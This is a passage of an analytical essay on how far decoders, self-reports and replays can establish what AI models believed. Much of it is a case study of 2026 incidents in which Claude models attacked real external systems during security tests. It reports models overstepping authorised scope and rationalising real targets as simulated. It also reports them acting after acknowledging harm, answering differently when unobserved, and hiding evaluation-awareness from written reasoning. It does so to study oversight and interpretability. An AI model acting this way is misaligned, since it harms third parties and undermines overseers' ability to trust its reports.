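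The content claim may involve both kinds of gap. Suppose that in training, every test also looked artificial. The company can lose the training data, and with it the evidence that the two always went together. Even with the data, people could disagree about whether a state that responded to both represented "this is a test" or "this looks artificial". New requests that separate the two would show how the model responds to each. Those responses could settle the question if they determine content, but not if content depends on what the state correlated with in training. A tool that translates activations into sentences would have to output one of the two wordings, but its output wouldn't show which theory of content is right.

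Jülich's list of reasons for an entry of Undetermined therefore needs one more, "no agreed standard." An investigator who reads "missing evidence" will look for a backup or an old configuration file, but finding one won't help if people haven't decided what counts as taking an exchange for a test.

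## Descriptions of internal states by decoders and by the model itself

Suppose somebody ran a decoder, a program that turns activations into English, on the activations from the refusal. It produced the sentence "the model took this for a test". The company kept the sentence but deleted the activations, so an investigator now has to decide how far to rely on a description of activations that nobody can examine again.

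Philosophers call evidence of this kind testimony. In the 18th century, Thomas Reid held that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to, while David Hume held that we need experience of how often such reports are true. Reid's view rests on a natural human tendency to tell the truth, and nobody has shown that decoders have a similar tendency. Hume's requirement is therefore safer for decoders, and for a model that answers questions about its own earlier behaviour.

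### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by taking a copy of the target model and training a small set of added weights. The oracle's prompt names a layer, contains a placeholder for each activation vector, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" When the oracle reaches a placeholder, the software adds the target's vector v to the oracle's own vector r at an early layer:

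r′ = r + ‖r‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so the formula keeps the direction of v and gives it the length of r.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the text that produced the activations. The researchers knew every answer from the text itself.

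They then tested the oracles on information that the text did not contain. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, models followed a coded instruction but would not reveal it. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

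If every number in the layer 20 vector had been half as large, the signal would have been 2.05, below the threshold of 3.0, instead of 4.1. But the oracle would have received the same input, because rescaling the vector removes the difference in size. So the oracle's answer can't establish the analyst's claim that the signal exceeded 3.0, even if the answer correctly describes what the model represented.

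### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for what a model represents without saying so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this problem by training two language models together. A verbalizer writes a description z of an activation vector h, and a reconstructor R tries to recover h from the description alone. Training reduces the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², and the verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

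FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even to be in English. Untrained verbalizers wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model reading the text must be "thinking about". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that English replaces the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns. Because training began with Claude's summaries, a phrase like "took this for a test" may partly reflect how Claude writes about other models.

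An autoencoder has one advantage over an oracle because it isn't given a question that could suggest the answer. An oracle asked "Did the model take this for a test?" can guess a plausible answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

The reconstructor can also turn an edited description into a change to the activations. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Subject to the limits of any such intervention,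 this is evidence that the descriptions captured something the reply depended on.

If the reconstructor still exists, an investigator could also use it to turn a stored description back into an approximate vector, but this would be a poor way to recover the deleted signal. An FVE of 0.7 is an average over all directions, and the unexplained 30% of the variance could include most of the variation along w. These autoencoders also discard the vector's length, as the oracles do.

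### Confidence, blind spots and confabulation

A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of getting such a score from four oracles. The test again used secret words, because every answer is then either right or wrong. Twenty words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The oracles were right in 17% to 65% of samples.

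Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful information. When the hidden word was "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one, and its average stated confidence was higher when it was wrong. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. In the same example, this gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Where the researchers could list the 20 possible words, having the oracle score each word was better still, and in one case more than doubled the oracle's accuracy.

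Both of the better methods need the vector. Once it is gone, nobody can ask the question another nineteen times, and a single stored sentence doesn't show whether the oracle would have produced it every time or one time in ten. Scoring a list has a further risk, because the result is always an answer from the list, even if none of them is right. If the list contains only "a test" and "a real request", the result can't show that the model treated the exchange as a joke.

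An oracle may also omit information that it has received. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a particular word. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, oracles trained on models with other secrets named it 71% of the time, and the oracle trained on the model hiding that word named it only 35% of the time. A simple classifier could still detect the word inside this last oracle, so the oracle had the information but didn't report it. The effect was smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret. If a model treats nearly everything as a test, an oracle trained on it might likewise stop mentioning tests, so an investigator shouldn't infer much from a description that leaves them out.

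Autoencoders more often err by adding unsupported claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. In their experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. In four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet a reader with only the descriptions could answer questions about the text's topic, grammar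 and other properties with 79% to 86% accuracy.

These results are consistent because a false detail can help the reconstructor. "A text about King Jungjong" may help it produce roughly the right vector for a text about some other Korean king. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he took this mainly as a sign that the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good. Choosing among 1,000 candidates requires only about ten bits of information, which a largely false paragraph can easily contain.

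Lek and colleagues judged claims against the text rather than the model's computation. A claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the model, which might represent a king the text never mentions. Their figures are therefore not error rates for content claims, but they do show that specificity is no reason to trust a fluent description more.

### What the model can draw on when someone asks it later

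The user could also have asked the model, in the next message, whether it had taken the request to be a test. If the software still had the key-value cache, the answer could have depended on more than the words of the conversation. The model computes the keys and values for layer 21 from the vectors that leave layer 20, where the analyst measured the signal. Attention at layer 21 uses these keys and values when the model processes the user's question, so information about the signal can reach the answer. Some of that information may be lost. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each layer stores 2,048 numbers per position, computed from a vector of 4,096.

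If the cache is gone and somebody loads the saved conversation weeks later, the software computes new keys and values from the text. With the same weights, settings and complete input, these will nearly match the originals, and the model's answer will be about as informative as it would have been at the time. But the answer will come from a new run, so the investigator still has to show that the two runs match. Anything about the original run that didn't come from the saved text and weights is lost, such as the effect of a flipped bit or of a system prompt that nobody logged. Pasting the transcript into a new message is worse, because it changes the position of every token and makes the model's own words part of a user's message.

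Even with the original cache, the model might answer from the text alone, as any reader could, without using its earlier states. "It looked like a test because the request was so artificial" would be a sensible answer whether or not the model used those states. Researchers have therefore tried changing a model's internal state while keeping the text the same.

### Experiments with injected concepts

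Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

- accuracy: the description is correct
- grounding: if the state had been different, the description would have been different too
- internality: the state influences the description inside the network, and not through text the model has already written
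- metacognitive representation: the model internally registers the fact about its own state, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

The last criterion excludes a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" because somebody has stimulated its features for love. Lindsey looked for indirect evidence that the model met this criterion, but didn't demonstrate it directly. He asked the model whether it noticed anything unexpected, since stimulation that makes it more likely to say "love" doesn't by itself make it answer "yes".

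For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activations when he asked about the word and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts", added one of the resulting vectors to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

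Given these figures, a positive report is much more informative than the absence of one. Suppose half of all trials involve an injection, the model reports 20% of them correctly, and it never gives a false alarm. A correct report then establishes that an injection occurred, but without such a report the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to about 44%. Reports were also much rarer without the explanation about injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected word.

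In another experiment, closer to an investigator's question, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said it was an accident. If he injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model was significantly less likely to call the word an accident, and it sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Injecting the vector after the word had appeared didn't have this effect. He gives the size of the change only in charts, where it is largest for Opus 4 and 4.1.

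This suggests that the model uses its earlier internal states to judge whether an output was its own, as someone who asks "Why did you refuse?" would hope. But in the experiment, the planted state led the model to claim falsely that it had chosen to say "bread". A report can therefore depend on a past state and still be wrong about what that state caused.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested access through the cache more directly. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation with fixed wording. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might read its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The words were the same in both conditions, so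 the difference must have come through the cached keys and values. If only the text had been saved and reloaded, the probability would have been 0.8% with or without the original injection.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Without the document, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, even though signs of it were visible in the middle layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. So a model may answer "no" because nothing happened or because of how the question was worded.

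Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found part of the mechanism. They altered one of ten positions in a text, and three small models identified the altered position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% by chance. One or two attention heads, called router heads, helped select the position. A separate group of 32 gate heads affected whether the model reported a change at all. Resetting the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the location.

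### Detecting something without knowing what it is

Noticing an injection may require very little knowledge of its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. The larger Qwen model claimed to detect up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with an influential account of human introspection, which holds that people often invent the reasons they give for their own behaviour.

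In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such models are specifically detecting changes to their internal states. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed Lindsey's test often described these trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance. A general sensitivity to odd situations would explain the results.

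Singh and colleagues argue that strong evidence of introspection must show both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that nobody could get the answer from the input alone. Second-order computation represents something about the model's own first-order states. In their example, a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold would be reliable but wouldn't monitor anything in this sense. They conclude that success in these tests hasn't shown that models can introspect, but they leave open whether models can.

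Zou and colleagues disagree, and count the detection of an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, does so internally, and isn't a direct translation of it. An investigator doesn't need to settle this dispute. An ordinary refusal involves no injection and perhaps nothing unusual, so detecting unusual states wouldn't show her whether the model took the request for a test. She needs the model to report the content of its state, and the models in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments were worst at that.

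Good performance on one task doesn't guarantee wider access to internal states either. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter model had to identify which of nine sentences had had its internal representation altered by the researchers. The model was right 89.6% of the time, but a simple classifier reading one of the model's vectors was right 99.1% of the time, so the answer was easy to extract. When the researchers made the change at a different layer, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. Similar classifiers found some information about the location of the change even in networks with random weights.

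### Reasoning written during the run

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the company logs this text, it has a record from the time of the run that can be read without a decoder, even if every activation is lost. The reasoning can also help cause the reply, because it is part of the model's input when the model generates the reply. Someone with the weights can test this by changing a sentence of the reasoning, letting the model continue, and checking whether the reply changes.

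Written reasoning leaves things out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this for Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 safety and capability evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each response, produced a description of the activation at each one, and counted the response as showing awareness of being in a test if any of the 50 descriptions indicated it. More than 5% of responses met this criterion in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, no response mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

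The comparison depends on the decoder's descriptions, but the odd-number experiment shows the same kind of omission without using a decoder. Adding the reward to the system prompt changed the model's answers from odd to even, and the model never mentioned the reward. Small changes to the prompt alter this result, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public API.

A model's written text can also contain what the decoder misses. On an evaluation that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail, the model's responses mentioned being in a test more often than the decoder's descriptions did. The 50 tokens described were only a small part of responses several thousand tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right beside a written remark about being tested didn't mention a test. An investigator should treat a written suspicion as good evidence that the suspicion played some part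 in the run, and the absence of one as weak evidence that the model had no suspicion.

### When a report passes on warrant

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a self-report counts as introspection only if the internal state is causally connected to what the report says about it. A decoder's report also needs a causal connection to the state it describes. If somebody fed the decoder a vector from the wrong run, its description might happen to be true, but it would not warrant a claim about the refusal. A description should therefore be stored with the run, layer and token it describes.

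A causal connection isn't enough if the decoder is often wrong, so its users need to know how often it has been right in cases that could be checked. Checking content claims is harder than it looks, because researchers know which word they trained a model to hide and which requests came from an evaluation, but not which requests the model took for an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check that their measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness of testing, fell when they pushed the other way, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. They warn that a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time.

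The report must also provide information beyond the text that everyone can already read. Suppose that, across all kinds of requests, a decoder writes "took this for a test" in 60% of the runs where that is true and 5% of the runs where it is false. If the sentence was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the decoder's writing it raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 92%. But perhaps the decoder mostly reacts to how artificial a request looks. Among artificial-looking requests, it might write the sentence in 70% of the runs where it is true and 56% of the runs where it is false. The refused request looked artificial, so the sentence would then raise the probability only from 50% to 56%. An investigator therefore needs the decoder's rates for requests like this one, which can't be worked out from its overall score.

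Finally, a decoder that is accurate on one kind of claim may not be accurate on another. Naming a secret word shows that a decoder can recover a concept, but not that it can distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", to use Chalmers's example. A fairer trial of the analyst's claim would include requests labeled as tests, requests that mention tests but contain good evidence that they are real, and requests for the model to imagine a test. A decoder that wrote "took this for a test" about all three would be detecting the topic of testing, and its confidence scores for secret words would not indicate how accurate it is on this claim.

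### A stored note without its vector

How much an investigator can do with the note about the refusal depends on what survived with it.

| What survives with the note | What she can still do |
|---|---|
| The weights, the complete input and the decoder | Recompute the vector, check that it matches the original run, and ask again many times |
| The weights and the decoder, but not the input | Measure the decoder's error rates on new requests of the same kind |
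| Only earlier test results for the decoder | Assume that they apply to this request |
| Nothing else | Establish that some program or person wrote the sentence |

The note hardly matters in the top row, because she can produce better evidence. It matters most in the second row. Suppose she finds that the decoder writes the sentence far more often for requests the model treats as tests, by some agreed standard, than for similar-looking requests it treats as real. She may then say that the model probably treated the exchange as a test. She would have to give the error rates and say whether the sentence was the decoder's only output or was picked from many. Picking can mislead badly, because even rare errors add up. If a decoder describes each token in a 50-token response, wrongly mentions a test in one description in a thousand, and makes its errors independently, about 5% of responses will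 have at least one such description.

Without the "probably", the claim stays Undetermined under Jülich's rule because there is no agreed standard. In the bottom two rows, the certificate is also inadequate because she cannot find out how the decoder behaves on requests like this one.

Deleting the vector also makes the note harder to correct. While the vector existed, a better decoder might have produced good evidence from it that the model took the request to be real, which Wright would call overriding evidence. After the deletion, new work on the old decoder can mostly only neutralise the note, for instance by showing that the decoder produces the same sentence for any request that mentions server logs. If nobody tests the decoder, the note may go unchallenged for years, but that shouldn't make anyone more confident in it.

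Storing the vector would have taken very little space. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions run to about 500 tokens, or 2 kB at four bytes per token, while a vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes about 8 kB. With a few more kilobytes per description, a company could keep the vector as evidence so that later investigators could examine it with better decoders.

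## What Claude models believed during four security incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to determine whether Claude models had mistaken real systems for part of a security test, a question much like the analyst's about the refusal. During the tests, the models had gained access to the systems of outside organisations. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

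The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Four runs used Claude Opus 4.7, one used Claude Mythos 5, one used an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and one used an unreleased research model. Anthropic had the transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote between actions, and could still run the models. Few investigators of a finished run will have this much access.

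### The July claim and its withdrawal

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the models mostly did what the tests asked but were mistaken about whether their environment was real. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's own conduct departs from what its developers intended. This judgement relied on a content claim, that the models took real systems for simulated ones, and a causal claim, that this mistake led them to attack.

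The evidence for both claims came mostly from the models' written reasoning. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if it were on the real internet, its plan would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company it had reached was real, and in two of them it argued that the company must be part of the exercise.

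In *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, Hua (2026) objected that nobody can reliably determine what a model believes at a given point, or even knows what it would mean for a model to believe something. Hua guessed, with about 80% confidence, that the models had rationalised, adopting whatever beliefs allowed them to continue the task. Hua also asked whether Anthropic had decoded the activations, inserted contrary reasoning, or steered the activations towards a belief that the situation was real.

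By the end of August, Anthropic was less sure of its account. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists among the open questions how far the models had realized they were on the real internet, and whether they had knowingly ignored signs that they were.

On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment. The company wrote that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now diagnosed both biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

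In Wright's terms, the September evidence mostly neutralised the July evidence without overriding it. The July evidence hadn't made the claim superassertible, since its support didn't hold up when investigators learned more. But Anthropic didn't establish that Mythos 5 had known the truth all along, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. The claim about belief, once asserted, therefore became undetermined rather than denied.

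### What the models wrote

In September, Anthropic still relied mainly on reading the model's reasoning. When Mythos 5 received new results from the systems it was using, its reasoning described them as part of the simulation 72% of the time, did not address whether they were real 27% of the time, and clearly called them signs of the real internet about 1% of the time. Anthropic then showed each result to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, and these copies judged 79% of the results likely to have come from real systems.

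The research model spent a long stretch of its run testing whether the internet was real. In its reasoning during that stretch, it counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy counted 66%.

Anthropic concludes that context biased both models' interpretation. Some of the gap between 79% and 1% may be reasonable, though, because the separate copies hadn't seen the statement that there was no internet access, and anyone who trusts that statement has a reason to regard a realistic website as fake. The statement doesn't excuse explaining away contrary evidence for hours, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to bias.

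Anthropic also suggests a less damning explanation for the mistake. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are uncertain, and a model with that tendency could be sincerely wrong.

Anthropic says this method is limited because models don't always write down everything they are thinking. Written reasoning can also persuade whoever reads it. One of the company's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it saw the reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

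### Questions nobody asked at the time

Anthropic also cut transcripts off at chosen points, added a question from a human, and sampled the model's answer. Nobody had asked these questions in the original runs, so each answer came from a new run that shared its earlier text with the original.

Mythos 5's answers varied greatly depending on when Anthropic asked. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero after the first compaction, a step in which software condenses the earlier text to make room for more. It jumped back to about 40% after the second. Shortening the transcript would probably not restore a settled belief, so the answers seem to have depended heavily on the text in the model's context.

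The answers also depended on the supposed audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was framed as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise.

When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it retreated to claiming that everything was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then, when challenged, called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Anthropic argues that if a model's answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of its beliefs. This doesn't quite follow, because a speaker can honestly revise an estimate, and a model may have no settled estimate until asked for one.

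The most serious limitation Anthropic reports is that the wording of a question changes the answer. When asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, it answered every time that it had no permission. Every answer from the research model likewise acknowledged at least some bias, but only after the questioner had described the bias to it.

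The early version of Opus 4.6 shows that the July claim conflated two content claims, "this is fake" and "this is real but within the rules." Either could lead a model to attack. None of this version's reasoning described the environment as simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the attacks as directed at infrastructure belonging to the exercise. When asked what it was targeting, it answered 79% of the time that the systems had been built for the exercise, and otherwise that they were real systems taking part in it. Anthropic has examined this run in much less depth than the others.

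### Replays with different evidence

To find out what the models' actions depended on, Anthropic edited the transcripts, let the models continue from the edited text, and had a language model grade the continuations. For longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the results of each action.

One of these experiments began just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, at action 67. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. After a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet, however, the model never carried out the plan by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

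These figures describe how Mythos 5 tends to act from that point, depending on which text it is given. Anthropic uses them to argue that the model's awareness of possible harm wasn't enough to deter it. This has good support as a claim about the model's tendencies, but less as a claim about the original run. As with the refusal, rates from separate replays don't show whether the same random draws would lead to the action in both conditions. Showing that would take paired replays with the same seeds.

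Inferring a belief from these rates is harder still. A model that writes "this may be real" and carries on might consider the chance small, or it might not let the thought affect its choice. The result of the plain statement suggests that Mythos 5 could proceed as long as a simulation remained possible. If so, part of the July causal claim still holds, because the model gave up its original route when the text ruled out a simulation.

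Another experiment suggests that belief may explain less than either account implies. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the same reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the biased reasoning.

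For Opus 4.7, the results of the edits fit better with what the model had written. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited continuations, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access wasn't permitted lowered this to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator to zero. Its behaviour therefore depended on signs of permission rather than signs that the company was real, as one would expect of a model that had already written that the company was real. This doesn't show that the model believed it had permission. In replays of key moments, its reasoning questioned ownership and authorisation only 1.5% of the time, so it may never have considered the matter.

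Anthropic notes that the edited text and invented results in these experiments can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and that a model may misbehave in a replay partly because the transcript already contains its earlier misbehaviour. Tests that start afresh avoid the second problem. In 150 new simulated tests, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in every such run its reasoning treated something about the situation as fake. But these tests really were simulations, so they can't show how the model comes to hold that idea when it is false.

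### A halt that seldom happened again

Near the end of its run, the research model wrote that it recognised the name of a real company. It declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. In July, Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign, consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but cautioned that this needed more testing.

Anthropic tested this for the September assessment by replaying the run from the same point for up to ten actions. The research model backed off in only 5.5% of continuations. Among the other models Anthropic tried from that point, Claude Mythos 5.1 backed off about 14% of the time, Mythos 5 less than 1%, and the rest never. The halt was therefore poor evidence that the research model would reliably stop.

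The model might have stopped later. If every stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 52% chance of stopping within 130 actions. If the decisions are strongly correlated, a model that has continued once may continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

None of this counts against the claim that the model stopped in the original run because it concluded that the company was real. The 5.5% measures how often such a stop happens, and the claim is about one that did happen. Other replays support the explanation. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. It always stopped when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement was that the situation was simulated. Reaching the conclusion seems to have been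 the unusual step, since the model reliably stopped once it did.

The strength of the evidence from the fictitious name depends on the number of replays. If the true rate were still 5.5%, there would be no halts in 40 replays about 10% of the time, and none in 100 replays about 0.4% of the time. The contrast between the two opening statements, 100% against zero, is much stronger evidence. But a sentence an investigator writes into the reasoning may have a greater effect than a conclusion the model reaches itself.

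### Decoded activations

Anthropic looked for differences between what the models wrote and what their activations encoded. It used natural language autoencoders and a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word.

In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens showed raised scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The autoencoders gave a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) whose reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation. Both results are consistent with the model having doubts it didn't write down.

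Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive, which seems right. The difference in word scores is small, and single words are hard to interpret. Autoencoders can produce made-up details, and Anthropic does not report how often they produce the same signal when a model correctly calls its surroundings simulated. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one description, a real web page had loaded, which could mean the page belonged to the outside world or just that it worked.

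The autoencoders also described some answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic counted such a signal as stable if it appeared in at least three of five descriptions. It found stable signals for 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. But Anthropic points out that these answers did argue that the situation was simulated, so such phrases may only summarise the text.

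For the research model, Anthropic found stable signals in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not act against a real target but continued anyway. It found none in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If the comparison included only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, finding none is weak evidence of a difference, because a group of 15 would contain no signal about 48% of the time at a rate of 10 in 210.

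Anthropic does not say whether the activations it decoded were stored during the original runs or recomputed from the transcripts. The activations behind the follow-up answers must be new, because nobody asked those questions at the time. Those behind the original reasoning were probably recomputed, since the company learned of the incidents only afterwards and developers rarely store activations. If so, the decoded doubts come from a later pass over the same text. Numerical differences between the two passes probably wouldn't create a pattern across 44 actions, but an error in reconstructing the compacted text might.

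Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about replays and decoded activations, which are sensitive to how researchers implement them. Yet both of the methods it trusts most depend on the model's own account, and Anthropic had acknowledged in its July report that relying on that account was a mistake.

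### Evidence from outside the company

Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that someone unconnected to the investigation correctly identified the software that Mythos 5 had published. Public traces like the published software can establish what a model did, but they reveal nothing about what it believed it was doing.

Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Anthropic says METR will have access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The first agreement covers eight weeks and can be extended. On 23 November, METR's list of publications contained no report on these incidents. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

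METR recommends in general that outside experts be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Analysing Mythos 5's training data could help show whether it had learned to assume that unfamiliar surroundings were simulated.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute complicates Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped Mythos 5. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, and Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic judged the model's behaviour severe. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when the institute specified that a real person was on the other side. The model often wrongly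 concluded that its targets were simulated, but it sometimes acknowledged that an action would be harmful and took it anyway. The two experiments used different situations and wording, so they don't contradict each other. If both are right, though, a false belief explains less of Mythos 5's behaviour than Anthropic's finding alone would suggest.

Some people doubt that belief is the right thing to look for. A commenter on Hua's post suggests that Mythos 5 was under pressure to write acceptable-looking reasoning and to finish its task, and that deciding it was in a simulation let it do both. Interpretability tools might then correctly show, the commenter adds, that the model had convinced itself of this. If so, the belief could be both sincere and a rationalisation, so evidence for one wouldn't count against the other.

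The models' actions can't establish what they believed either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may do something bad for benign reasons, and that researchers who have looked more closely at worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations. Anthropic's investigation instead moved from a benign explanation to a less benign one, but it did not show that any model knowingly attacked a target it considered out of bounds.

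### What the evidence entitles anyone to assert

| Statement about the original runs | Standing |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated | Warranted by the transcript |
| Mythos 5 believed this throughout | Open |
| Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real | Open, with only weak evidence in favour |
| Opus 4.7 treated the company as real | Warranted: its reasoning and later answers agree |
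| Opus 4.7 believed it had permission | Open: it may not have considered the question |
| The research model stopped because it had concluded that the company was real | Probable: its words, its action and the replays agree |

The random seeds and exact execution settings would have been most useful for the last of these. An investigator could use them to reproduce the halt, then change only the company's name and see whether the model still stopped. They would also allow paired replays of Mythos 5 at action 67.

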